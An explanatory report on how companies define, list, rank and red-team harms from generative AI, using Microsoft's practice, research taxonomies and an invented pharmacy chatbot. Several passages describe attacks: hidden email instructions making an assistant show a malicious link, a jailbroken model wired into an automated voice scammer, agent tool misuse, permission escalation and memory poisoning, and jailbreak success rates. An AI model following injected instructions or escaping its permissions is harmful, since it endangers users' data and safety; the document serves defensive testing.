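# How companies identify and measure harms from generative AI

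## What counts as a harm and who looks for it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code in reply to a request. It runs on a model, which a company trains on very large collections of such material until the model can continue or complete almost anything a user supplies. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, can draft a letter, write a program or comment on a rash, and people ask it about serious matters. Microsoft reports in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) that its consumer products, including search, receive more than 50 million health questions a day. Some replies are wrong, demeaning or dangerous, and some users want help with fraud or violence. The companies that build and sell these systems look for such problems before and after release and try to measure them.

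A harm is damage that an AI system helps cause to a person, group, organisation or society. A risk is a possible harm, considered together with its likelihood and severity. A developer trains a model or substantially modifies one, while a deployer uses a model, often another company's, in a product or in its own work. Either can add safeguards, such as filters on requests and replies, checks on accounts, or required human approval for an action. When large developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which reports the safety tests they ran on it.

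### Outputs, actions and people harmed

An AI system can produce a harmful output or take a harmful action without anyone being harmed. If a chatbot states the wrong dose of a medicine, the output is harmful, but the reader may ignore or check it. A person is harmed only when someone takes that dose and falls ill. An agent, a system in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over several steps, can take a harmful action such as emailing a confidential file to a stranger. In that case, a person is harmed only when the stranger uses what is in the file. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes a similar distinction between "AI incidents", where harm is actual, and "AI hazards", where it is potential.

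Companies mostly measure model outputs and actions. A laboratory can generate thousands of these in a day without hurting anyone, whereas injuries happen out of its sight and usually have several causes. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites reviews in which most safety evaluations score single replies to prompts that researchers wrote. Those reviews cover the whole field, including academic work, but the benchmark results that large developers publish when they release models have much the same form. There is less data on the harms themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds many documented cases of AI-generated scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

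Investigating even one suspected harm can take a lot of work. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to open files without leaving the usual entry in an audit log. Microsoft analysed more than 90 million security logs before reporting that it had found no evidence of harm to customers. A company that scores outputs avoids this work, but it has to assume how often a bad output leads to an injury.

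### Why ordinary software testing falls short

A conventional software test supplies a fixed input and compares the result with the correct one. Early machine learning was tested in much the same way. Ray's *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track* describes how the Microsoft researcher Hanna Wallach began by checking whether a model had found the cats in a picture or transcribed someone's exact words. But a question such as "how should I deal with my debts?" has no single correct answer. Many replies would be acceptable and many harmful, so a tester has to define the harm before anyone can look for it.

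That definition is hard to write. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*, a 2023 interview, Wallach points out that there is no tape measure for stereotyping. Her team found that many existing tests grouped distinct problems together as "bias" or "toxicity", with no clear definition of what they measured. Adapting a test to a particular product often took as much effort as creating a new one, so the team built its own.

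The same request can also get different replies. A language model picks each next word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random starting points. Another language model, acting as a judge, labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one label. At temperature zero, which ought to remove the chance element, 5 to 12 per cent still did, probably partly because of small differences in how the chips carry out arithmetic and partly because the judge was inconsistent. Larger commercial models may vary less, but a tester who sends each request only once cannot tell how much the replies vary.

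Whether a response is harmful also depends on context, including who is asking and why. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may come from a worried parent, a novelist or someone in despair. Wallach observes that it is acceptable for a chatbot to describe violence when retelling the plot of a film, but not to threaten a user with violence. Microsoft gives the example of a user who mentions calf pain but not a recent long-haul flight, which would change the advice.

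Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this effect in *Safe for Whom?*. They collected advice on health and money from three leading models of 2025, and had professionals in those fields write profiles of users at low, medium and high vulnerability, with details such as debt, illness and isolation. A model judge rated each reply twice on a seven-point scale, once with no information about the user and once with a profile. Without a profile, the replies averaged about 5, or "safe". With one, the average fell to about 3, "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users, but held steady or rose for low-vulnerability users. Adding up to five personal details to the request did not fully close the gap. The researchers call the study exploratory, and they did not validate the judge against human experts at scale. A judge given a profile that mentions debt and chronic illness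 may mark down almost any advice. The two-point drop is therefore a rough figure, although ratings fell for all three models and both subjects when the user was highly vulnerable.

Companies first approached these problems with methods from older work. Social media firms had long employed moderators and trained classifiers to remove abusive posts, though users, not the firms' own products, produced those posts. Fairness researchers had compared how well systems performed for different groups of people, notably in the 2018 Gender Shades audit of commercial face analysis. In the summer of 2022, an internal Microsoft committee quickly evaluated an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and found stereotyping, invented statements and highly persuasive language. Microsoft then built GPT-4 into its search engine as Bing Chat, and Wallach's group, which had spent eight months on a framework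 for measuring unfairness, extended it to cover other kinds of harmful content and longer conversations. Over the same months, red teaming, a practice from computer security of deliberately trying to make a system fail in harmful ways, became central to AI safety work.

### Capability, failure rate and prevalence

Public discussion of a model's safety often confuses three quantities. Capability is what the model can do, for instance whether it can write working malicious code. Testers try to get the model's best performance, sometimes with the safeguards off. The failure rate is the share of test cases in which the system did the harmful thing. Prevalence is how often harmful exchanges occur in real use, as a share of conversations or users.

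A model can have high capability and a low failure rate, or the reverse. A very capable model may refuse nearly every dangerous request but still provide the material in response to a jailbreak, a request written to get around its trained refusals. A weak model may comply every time but get the chemistry wrong. Kempermann and colleagues make a related distinction between a model's capabilities and its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. A failure rate is one way to measure a propensity.

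Failure rate and prevalence are linked by what people ask. If a share *s* of conversations contains a given type of request, and the system fails on a fraction *f* of those, then

prevalence = *s*₁*f*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂ + … , summed over every type of request.

Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in Larsen's test, fully complied in 5.9 per cent of its replies to harmful requests. Suppose, with invented shares, that one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request. There would then be 59 harmful conversations in a million. Now suppose that half of all conversations contain an ordinary health question and that the system gets 1 per cent of those dangerously wrong. That would produce 5,000 harmful conversations in a million, far more than the harmful requests do, despite the lower failure rate. A company may still worry more about the rarer ones if they are severe enough. The calculation also assumes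 that *f* describes requests as real users phrase them, and a rate from researchers' prompts may differ considerably.

System cards mostly report capability results and failure rates, because no one can measure how often a model causes harm in use before people have used it. Better safety scores from one release to the next can also be misleading. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cites analyses in which scores on safety benchmarks often rose with general ability, whether or not anyone had improved the protections. It borrows the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety.

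### The order of work

A company first lists the harms that its system might cause, then looks for examples through red teaming and users' complaints. It measures how often each failure happens in controlled tests, monitors live use, and decides what results are good enough for release. Wallach warns against fixing a failure before measuring it. A red teamer who gets one demeaning reply has shown that such replies are possible, but without measurement nobody knows how common they are or whether a fix reduced them.

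Microsoft describes a process much like this one for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. Reviewers and red teamers identified the risks of jailbreaks, harmful content, inaccuracy and prompt injection, in which someone diverts the system from the user's task by hiding instructions in material it reads. The product team then tested for each risk. It made the agent ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had given permission in the original instructions. A limited group of customers got the product in late March 2026, and general release followed in June. Microsoft describes the test scores only as showing "a higher degree of resistance" and gives no failure rate.

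A limited release lets a company track harms among real users, while few people are exposed, before it decides whether to expand access. The company then decides again before each further expansion. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) likewise recommends testing at several points in development, followed by gradual launches that let a company watch for abuse. For the most severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, developers base the decision on frontier safety policies, which are their own written rules about what protections a model needs if it has certain abilities.

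Microsoft arranges its whole programme by four functions from the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the wording of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) and, for the last of them, of Microsoft, they come to this:

- Govern: set policies, give named people responsibility, and carry both through all the other work.
- Map: establish what the system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong.
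- Measure: test and monitor the risks from the map, before deployment and during it.
- Manage: put mitigations in place until the risks are at an acceptable level.

Listing harms is part of mapping, and scoring and tracking them are part of measuring. Searching for them can fall under either. Wallach treats red teaming as a way of identifying harms, while Microsoft's 2026 report classes it as measurement. Microsoft also treats the release decision as a separate stage. NIST does not require a set order and says the actions in its framework are not a checklist. It is now revising the framework and has also issued a Generative AI Profile, which applies it to generative systems.

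### Who does the work

At Microsoft, the product team makes the first assessment by answering a short set of factual questions about what it is building. The answers determine which requirements apply. A central AI Red Team attacks the most important products and carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Policy staff in the Office of Responsible AI review sensitive uses, including systems that could injure someone or affect a person's access to healthcare. They received over 450 such cases in the year to June 2026. Researchers such as Wallach's group define a reported problem and develop a test for it, other teams devise the fix, and the researchers measure the problem again.

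Companies bring in outsiders for expertise they lack. Over the same year, Microsoft worked with ten firms on general red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on biological, chemical and cyber weapons and similar dangers. Members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians helped evaluate Copilot Health, a service that answers questions using a user's own medical records. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they don't include how many serious failures the work found. Few firms have a comparable staff, but NIST asks that, at a minimum, people who did not build the system help assess it.

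A company's part in looking for harms also depends on whether it develops AI systems or deploys them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counts an organisation as a deployer even if only its own employees use the system, which includes a great many employers. One company can do both. Microsoft's internal standard now has a chapter for what it develops and another for applications it takes from other companies. Under the second, staff are instructed to study the original developer's documentation, assess the risks of the particular use, watch for problems after launch and inform users of the system's limits.

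A deployer that buys access to a model typically uses it through the developer's servers. It cannot inspect the training data, and it may be unable to test the model with the developer's safeguards switched off. The developer can do both, but knows little about who will use the model. NIST notes that an organisation handling one stage of a system's life often cannot fully see or control what happens at the others. If Kempermann and colleagues are roughly right about vulnerable users, a good result in a system card cannot establish that a model is safe for a clinic's patients or a lender's customers. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) calls for studying people as they use a system, as well as the system in isolation, and the deployer is usually the one able to observe those people.

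Suppose a deployer is a pharmacy chain whose customer assistant runs on a model bought from a developer and handles 200,000 conversations a week. The chain's pharmacists know what customers tend to get wrong about their medicines, but nobody at the chain can see how the developer trained the model.

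## Listing the harms to look for

A company can only test for harms that someone has thought of. Staff at the pharmacy chain would probably think of wrong doses and leaked prescriptions, but might never consider a customer whose dialect the assistant misunderstands. Companies fill such gaps with harm taxonomies, which are organised lists of kinds of harm. They can compile one from laws and their own rules, published research, an analysis of the particular product, or the experience of the people it affects. Each source turns up harms that the others tend to miss.

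### Laws and company policy

Lawyers and policy staff can list what the law forbids or requires, then add what the company's usage policy forbids customers to do. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its internal standard. It keeps a central catalogue of dozens of legal and policy risks, in categories that include security, privacy and psychosocial harm (damage to people's mental health or relationships). One of its own policies covers products that remember users and hold open-ended conversations. It requires product teams to prevent human-like behaviour and set boundaries against emotional entanglement, with stronger protections for young people. Government guidance can supply more risks, such as the twelve in NIST's Generative AI Profile.

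A list of this kind shows staff which failures would break a law or a promise to customers, but it can omit unintentional errors. Microsoft publishes eleven categories of harmful content to guide its handling of problems that outsiders report: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; information integrity; election integrity; sexual content; hate speech; self-harm; inciting violence; inappropriate language; fairness; malicious uses; and child sexual exploitation. "Information integrity" covers only false or misleading content that someone created to deceive or manipulate the public, and none of the eleven clearly fits an unintentionally wrong answer about a medicine. Microsoft warns that the list is not exhaustive, and it tests its own products for inaccuracy under the heading of product malfunction. But a company that copied only the public list would miss one of the most likely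 ways for a health assistant to hurt someone.

### Research taxonomies

Academic lists are broader. The *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2022) contains 21 risks, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Shelby and colleagues grouped the harms of algorithmic systems in general under five themes, as listed in *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026): representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and societal. A representational harm is a demeaning or stereotyped portrayal of a group. An allocative harm is an unfair share of jobs, loans or other opportunities, and a quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some people than for others.

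So many of these lists now exist that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere maintain a database of them. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, searched for classifications of AI risks and found 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945, stopping when machine-learning software indicated that the rest were unlikely to be relevant, then read 91 in full and kept 43. Another 31 were added later at the suggestion of experts. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 entries from these 74 documents. The number of separate risks is smaller, because documents often describe the same problem in different words. They also use the same word for different problems. For example, "privacy" may refer to a model leaking its training data or to government surveillance.

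The researchers classify each entry by cause and by effect. For the cause, they record whether a human or an AI system creates the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Causes matter to a company because different causes require different tests. For example, a customer's records might reach a stranger because an attacker extracted them or because the assistant opened the wrong file, and a test for one would not reveal the other.

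For the effect, the repository has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into 24 subdomains, and one incident can belong to several. An unsafe dose could count as false information, overreliance on AI or a lack of robustness. The numbering also varies between versions. Slattery and colleagues number fraud 4.3, after cyberattacks and weapons, while MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* puts it before them, at 4.2. A company that files its test results under these numbers should note which version it used.

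A broad taxonomy is most useful for checking whether a product team has overlooked whole areas of harm, but the team still has to work out which areas matter most for its product. Only 7 per cent of the documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3 per cent mention the welfare of AI systems. Those figures measure how many documents mention a risk, and a new kind of harm may be common in use before many documents describe it. The subdomains are also too general to show much about how a particular product would fail. Someone at the pharmacy chain still has to turn "false or misleading information" into a specific mistake about a specific medicine.

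### Threat modelling

Threat modelling, a method from computer security, supplies that detail. Staff take one product and work out who could cause damage with it, by what steps, and with what result. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the model that Microsoft's red team uses. They illustrate it with an assistant that summarises a user's emails:

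- **System:** the whole product under examination, here the email assistant.
- **Actor:** the person whose behaviour the testers imitate, here a scammer. It can also be an ordinary user who means no harm.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the stages of an attack, the methods used in them, and the exact steps needed to repeat it. The scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction to display a malicious link.
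- **Weakness:** the flaw that lets the attack work. Language models often struggle to distinguish their instructions from the material they read.
- **Impact:** what happens as a result. If the user clicks on the link, it may steal data or install malicious software.

The red team starts with impact, the last part of this model, and works backwards to the ways of causing it. The team finds that this approach is more likely to uncover problems that matter outside the laboratory than starting from a favourite attack. To anticipate impacts, the team considers what the system can do and where people will use it. A small AI model may be unable to read encoded instructions that a larger one would understand, so testing it for that attack would waste time. The same model poses far more danger when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction.

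Threat modelling can also add harms that no taxonomy yet contains in usable form. Bullwinkel and colleagues explored how someone might exploit a persuasive new model. They jailbroke it so that it would try to scam people, gave it information on persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. The test showed that someone could build such a system from available parts, but the team did not measure how many people would fall for it.

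Agents need a longer analysis because they take actions as well as answer questions. In its 2026 report, Microsoft describes a new method for agents that covers four further threats. In tool misuse, an agent uses a legitimate tool, such as a payment system, in a harmful way. In permission escalation, it gains access that nobody meant it to have. In memory poisoning, someone plants false information in the agent's memory, which affects later tasks. In interference between agents, the actions or messages of one agent disrupt the work of another. Most of these threats are limited in an assistant that only answers questions, but they grow once it can change an order or remember a customer between visits.

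Threat modelling is limited by the knowledge of the people doing it. Security engineers can consult public catalogues of known attacks and can easily imagine a scammer. They may find it harder to imagine how a careful, honest answer could hurt a user whose life is very different from theirs.

### People who use the system

Kim, Tanase and Mallon, all of Microsoft, chose to develop their list of disability harms with people who have disabilities rather than start from an existing taxonomy. More than 100 people with disabilities took part in five one-hour online workshops and described failures from their own use of AI. Red teamers and people with disabilities also tried out several models together. In five further sessions, the group kept a category only if it appeared in models' replies and the people it concerned recognised it as harmful. Contributors with disabilities could veto any category.

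The twelve remaining categories include some that a general safety list would probably miss, such as pity and "digital strain", in which a very long or badly organised reply overloads a reader who has difficulty processing text. Others cover advice to hide a disability and replies that reinforce a harmful pattern of thought. For example, a user who was afraid to leave the house asked for everything that could go wrong outside, and the model gave a full list. In another case, a blind user who asked how to cook an egg got instructions to touch the hot pan.

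To test the taxonomy, the researchers sent 175 prompts to three models released in 2024 or 2025 and had people with disabilities label the 525 replies. Two people judged each reply, and a fifth rater settled disagreements. The final labels marked 23.6 per cent of replies as harmful. Ordinary questions, not meant to provoke a bad reply, produced harmful ones about 14 per cent of the time. But the first two judges disagreed on 27 per cent of replies, and their agreement about pity was barely better than chance, so the percentages depend a good deal on who does the judging. The list itself may still be sound, but it probably has gaps, since the researchers recruited workshop participants through a disability network for employees, and people who cannot find work may face different harms.

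Workshops take time and reach few people. Rowe and colleagues, at Google and the University of Edinburgh, instead collected 5.7 million posts made on 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model selected about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm or distress from AI, summarised each one and extracted the complaints as short phrases. It merged similar phrases into about 43,000, then sorted the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without being given an existing taxonomy. The study's computing cost about $3,500.

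Two researchers then compared the result with MIT's 24 subdomains. They judged that it fully covered 13 and partly covered eight. In the subdomain on cyberattacks and weapons, for example, it left out weapons. It did not cover the concentration of power, environmental harm or the welfare of AI systems. More than 70 per cent of the posts were about harm to the person writing, and people can seldom trace society-wide damage to one product.

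The posts yielded harms that the researchers did not find in MIT's list. These included unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, the use of people's data for training without consent, extra work caused by adopting AI too early, and grief when a company withdraws a chatbot that someone has grown attached to. Some of these are subdivisions of MIT's existing categories. For instance, the researchers' own comparison matches the gig workers' complaints to MIT's subdomains on unequal performance and on inequality and employment. Grief over a lost chatbot is harder to match to MIT's list. It accounted for about 8,500 posts, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. A company monitoring these forums would have seen the reaction within days.

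Nobody verified that the events in the posts took place, and about 30 per cent of the selected posts that the researchers checked did not describe an AI harm. The most common category, with 45 per cent of posts, was user frustration. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general public, so a pharmacy's older customers would rarely appear. Post counts are therefore a poor guide to how common a harm is. The posts are more useful for finding possible harms to investigate. Rowe and colleagues say that the same method works on support tickets and customer feedback, which would better reflect a deployer's own users.

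### A register for the pharmacy chain

Suppose that the invented pharmacy chain uses all these sources and records what it finds in a harm register. For each harm, the register states who would suffer, how, and what evidence would show that it was happening. Five of its entries might look like this:

| Harm | Who is hurt | How it happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe dose advice | The customer, or a child or relative in their care | The assistant gives too high a dose or omits a dangerous interaction, and someone follows the advice | Pharmacists find errors when they check replies against official medicine information; customers report bad reactions |
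| Missed suicide risk | A customer in crisis, and their family | The assistant treats a question about a fatal amount as a routine query and does not direct the customer to help | Clinicians find missed warning signs in test conversations and in samples of real ones |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | The other customer | The assistant retrieves the wrong record, or someone tricks it into revealing one | Testers see invented records, planted in one account, appear in another; access logs show mismatched accounts |
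| Prompt injection | Customers, and the chain itself | The assistant reads a web page or document with hidden instructions and displays a false link or sends data out | Test documents with hidden instructions succeed; logs show actions that no customer requested |
| Worse service in some dialects | Customers who speak or write in those dialects | The assistant misunderstands the question, answers vaguely or wrongly refuses | Pharmacists score replies to the same questions in different dialects and find a gap |

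The evidence column matters because complaints would reveal only some of these harms. A customer who receives useless answers may complain or may just stop using the assistant. Someone whose prescription appeared on a stranger's screen will probably never know. If the assistant misses a suicide risk, the family may not know the conversation took place.

Prompt injection is the only entry that is a technique rather than a result. What Bullwinkel and colleagues call the impact could be a stolen password or the display of another customer's data, which already has its own row. The chain can reasonably keep a separate row for prompt injection, since testing for hidden instructions takes different skills, but it should count each incident only once.

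The dialect entry needs a definition of fair treatment. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, divide unfairness into three parts: the harm or benefit at stake, the factors that may justify a difference, and the factors that should make no difference. They call a system fair if

F(*b* | *s*, *d*) = F(*b* | *s*′, *d*),

where F is the distribution of the harm or benefit *b*, *d* stands for the factors that may justify a difference, and *s* and *s*′ are any two groups that differ only in ways that should not matter. For the pharmacy, *b* could be a correct and usable answer, *d* the customer's medical circumstances and *s* the dialect. A customer with kidney disease may properly receive different advice from one without it. Two customers with the same condition and the same question should have an equal chance of a correct answer,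 however they phrase it. A safeguard can cause the gap. Truong and colleagues cite earlier research in which measures of toxicity flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content, because they took no account of dialect.

### Comparing published lists

The chain can check its register against published lists, though each divides harms differently. The closest matches for the five entries are:

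| Harm in the register | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Microsoft | Rowe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe dose advice | False or misleading information | No clear match | Factual hallucinations and confabulations |
| Missed suicide risk | Overreliance and unsafe use | Self-harm, in part | Severe mental health crises and self-harm facilitation |
| Another customer's data | Compromise of privacy | Input extraction | Exposure and leaks of personal information |
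| Prompt injection | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Prompt injection | Prompt injection and jailbreaking exploits |
| Worse service in some dialects | Unequal performance across groups | Fairness | Algorithmic discrimination and demographic disparity |

The lists agree most on security and are weakest on failures to act. Microsoft's self-harm category covers content that promotes, glorifies or encourages self-harm, but a reply that misses a suicide risk may do none of these and be polite and accurate. Kim and colleagues come closer to covering this failure with their category for replies that deepen a mental health crisis, though they wrote it for people with disabilities. Shared tests may eventually cover both health entries in the register. Microsoft belongs to a task force on psychosocial risks at AILuminate, a safety testing project run by the industry consortium MLCommons, where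 members are discussing tests for crisis prevention and unqualified advice from AI.

### Ranking the harms

A company that lists dozens of harms has to choose which to examine first. It can weigh how severe and how likely each harm would be, how many people a single fault would affect, and whether the damage would be reversible.

Severity ratings are most developed for security flaws. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the company's ratings to flaws specific to AI, and the current version rates them mainly by their consequences. Prompt injection is "critical" if an attacker can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is "important" if the user has to click on something first. A flaw that reveals what other users typed is "important" if the material is confidential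 and "low" if it is general or public. Staff also consider how easy the flaw is to exploit.

Other guides define severity levels differently. Red Hat, a software company, rates flaws that let attackers steal other users' data from a model as only "moderate". Microsoft's *Prioritize security issues*, a general guide for engineers, lists the disclosure of sensitive information as an example of a critical threat. Outsiders therefore need to know how a company defines its ratings to interpret them.

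Harmful content is harder to grade, probably because the damage depends heavily on who reads it. Red Hat does not class it as a security vulnerability. Microsoft says in its 2026 report that its classification sets severity levels for both content and security, but the published classification marks content only as in or out of scope, "without severity ratings". Staff decide whether content is in scope by considering how detailed the reply was, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the system.

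A common shortcut is to score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply them. But these scores show only an order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase. A harm with severity 3 and likelihood 2 scores 6, so it ranks above one with severity 5 and likelihood 1, which scores 5. Yet the second harm is 100 times as severe and a tenth as likely, so its expected damage is ten times as great. On these scales, adding the scores would give the right order (5 against 6). But few companies could say how large each step is, so neither the sum nor the product has a clear meaning.

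Scores also depend on who assigns them. When four people rated how harmful the DisaBench prompts were on a five-point scale, their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Multiplied by a likelihood of 4, those medians would give totals of 8 and 16 for the same prompts. But the four ranked the categories in almost the same order. Kim and colleagues also rated three kinds of severity (the time available to respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person) and did not combine them. They point out that dangerous physical advice may have no legal consequence, while denying someone the vote may pose no immediate physical danger. A prompt's severity explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in whether a model gave a harmful reply, so a company cannot infer likelihood from severity.

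A safer method is to keep the ratings separate and agree on a few rules for using them. Frontier developers do something similar for the most extreme risks, strengthening protections when a model reaches a capability threshold. The pharmacy chain could decide to put any harm that could kill someone at the top, even if it seems unlikely. Unsafe doses and missed suicide risks would then come first. Disclosure of customers' data might follow, because it can't be undone and one fault in how the assistant looks up records could expose many people. Prompt injection would rank much higher if the assistant could open customers' records than if it could only read product pages.

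Companies can easily underrate the harm of worse service in some dialects. A single vague answer does little damage, but the same customers would get poor answers week after week. If the assistant misunderstands a question about medicine, it could also recommend an unsafe dose.

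## Searching for failures by red teaming

The pharmacy chain's register lists possible failures. Staff can find out which of them the assistant will produce by red teaming, which means trying to cause the failures before a customer does.

In benchmarking, a company gives a system a fixed set of requests and reports the share it handles badly, which makes it easy to compare two models or two versions of one. But a benchmark covers only harms that somebody has already defined, while red teamers can change course after every reply and may find harms nobody listed. Red teamers can prove that a failure exists but can't measure how common it is, because they choose requests they expect to cause trouble and pursue the ones that work. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat red teaming and benchmarking as separate jobs, and other teams at Microsoft run the standard benchmarks.

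Finding no failures in red teaming is weak evidence that none exist. If a request produces a dangerous reply once in 1,000 tries on average, a tester who sends it 50 times has only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing one.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red teaming" to a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency began using independent teams to attack classified computer systems and report the weaknesses. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, at first to look for security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models.

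Generative AI brought people from outside computer security into red teaming. OpenAI has used external testers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. That same year, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, for which they paid crowdworkers, people who take short jobs online, to make chatbots behave badly. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks, all of which Anthropic published so that others could test their own models. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this exercise alongside five others. Anthropic's crowdworkers and the testers at a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some of the crowdworkers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

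### Choosing the scope and the testers

Before red teaming starts, the company has to decide which version of the system to test, which harms to look for and who might cause or suffer them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting each area of testing from a hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own when testing GPT-4, while misleading and biased pictures mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

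The scope largely determines who should do the testing. A company's own staff can start early, see confidential details and work without long contracts, but they also share the developers' assumptions. In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), one red teamer said that colleagues who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs where the training suggests they will be, and become less creative. An internal team may also hesitate to recommend stopping a release its employer wants.

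Hired experts can judge replies that others can't. For example, scientists helped OpenAI examine how well its o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. Outsiders also have less reason to judge the product leniently, although they usually lack the power to delay its release. Their time is expensive, and early access to a model may give them an advantage in their own research or business.

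Crowds cost less and bring many backgrounds and ways of phrasing a question. But someone with half an hour will probably look for easy failures, and may not test for harms that take patience or specialist knowledge to find. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024 gave a crowd plenty of time and open instructions. They think doing so might reveal a wider range of harms, if experts then helped judge the results.

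People whom a failure would affect can recognise harms that others overlook, as the disability workshops at Microsoft showed. Professionals are not always good substitutes for them. A developer of a therapy chatbot told Ren and colleagues that psychologists had advised on its training, yet users were confused or annoyed when it sent them standard psychological questionnaires, so his team had to shorten the questionnaires. Few of the red teamers in the same interviews drew on research about users. When asked whom they were trying to protect, the red teamers gave vague answers that varied from teenagers to the customers of one online shop.

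A company can combine these groups. Staff might explore first and pick out the worrying areas, experts might then test those in depth, and a wider group might try the finished product.

### What testers can reach

Testers who use a bare model, without safeguards, learn what it is able to do. Testers who use the full product learn what a customer could get out of it. Ahmad and colleagues set out the trade-offs between several levels of access, which come to roughly this:

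| What testers use | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An early model without safeguards | The dangers the model would pose if nothing held it back | How the released product will behave, and possibly the model's full ability, since early versions are harder to use |
| A model with some safeguards | Whether its trained refusals hold up | Most of the protections around the model |
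| The full product before release | Whether refusals, filters and other protections work together | Some of the monitoring and enforcement that a live service has |
| The live product | Everything that protects real users, including action against accounts | Any chance to fix the failure before users meet it |

An AI product can fail in ways that have nothing to do with its model. In one Microsoft test, an AI service for processing videos relied on an outdated piece of ordinary software that could have given an attacker access to the company's internal systems. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the flaw. The service's engineers updated the component and cut it off from the network. Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teaming concentrates on models and neglects the software, staff and decisions around them, including insiders who might abuse their access.

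Deployers are in a better position to red team than they may think. The pharmacy chain can test its assistant with the records, documents and instructions that the developer has never seen.

### Open or narrow instructions

A company can tell its testers to find anything harmful. This suits a new kind of system, whose failures nobody can yet predict, but testers may spend time on failures that don't matter to the product. If the danger is already known, the company can instead name one harm and explain how to record it. The findings are then easier to compare, though testers may miss something worse.

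In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the wording of instructions matters. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length and whether they defined harm. They then took five real sets of instructions from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For each version, an attacker model produced 100 attacks and sent them to five target models. A judge model scored the 20,812 replies that remained after some technical failures.

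Overall, attacks succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1 per cent at the middle level of detail and 17.3 per cent at the most specific. These averages combine opposite patterns for physical and psychological harm. For physical harm, more detailed instructions succeeded less often, partly because naming a severe danger made the best-guarded model refuse. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best, at 22.7 per cent. Instructions that included examples of attacks succeeded more often than those without (21.7 against 14.4 per cent), while those that defined the harm succeeded less often (15.1 against 18.7). Switching to another kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for switching to another target model.

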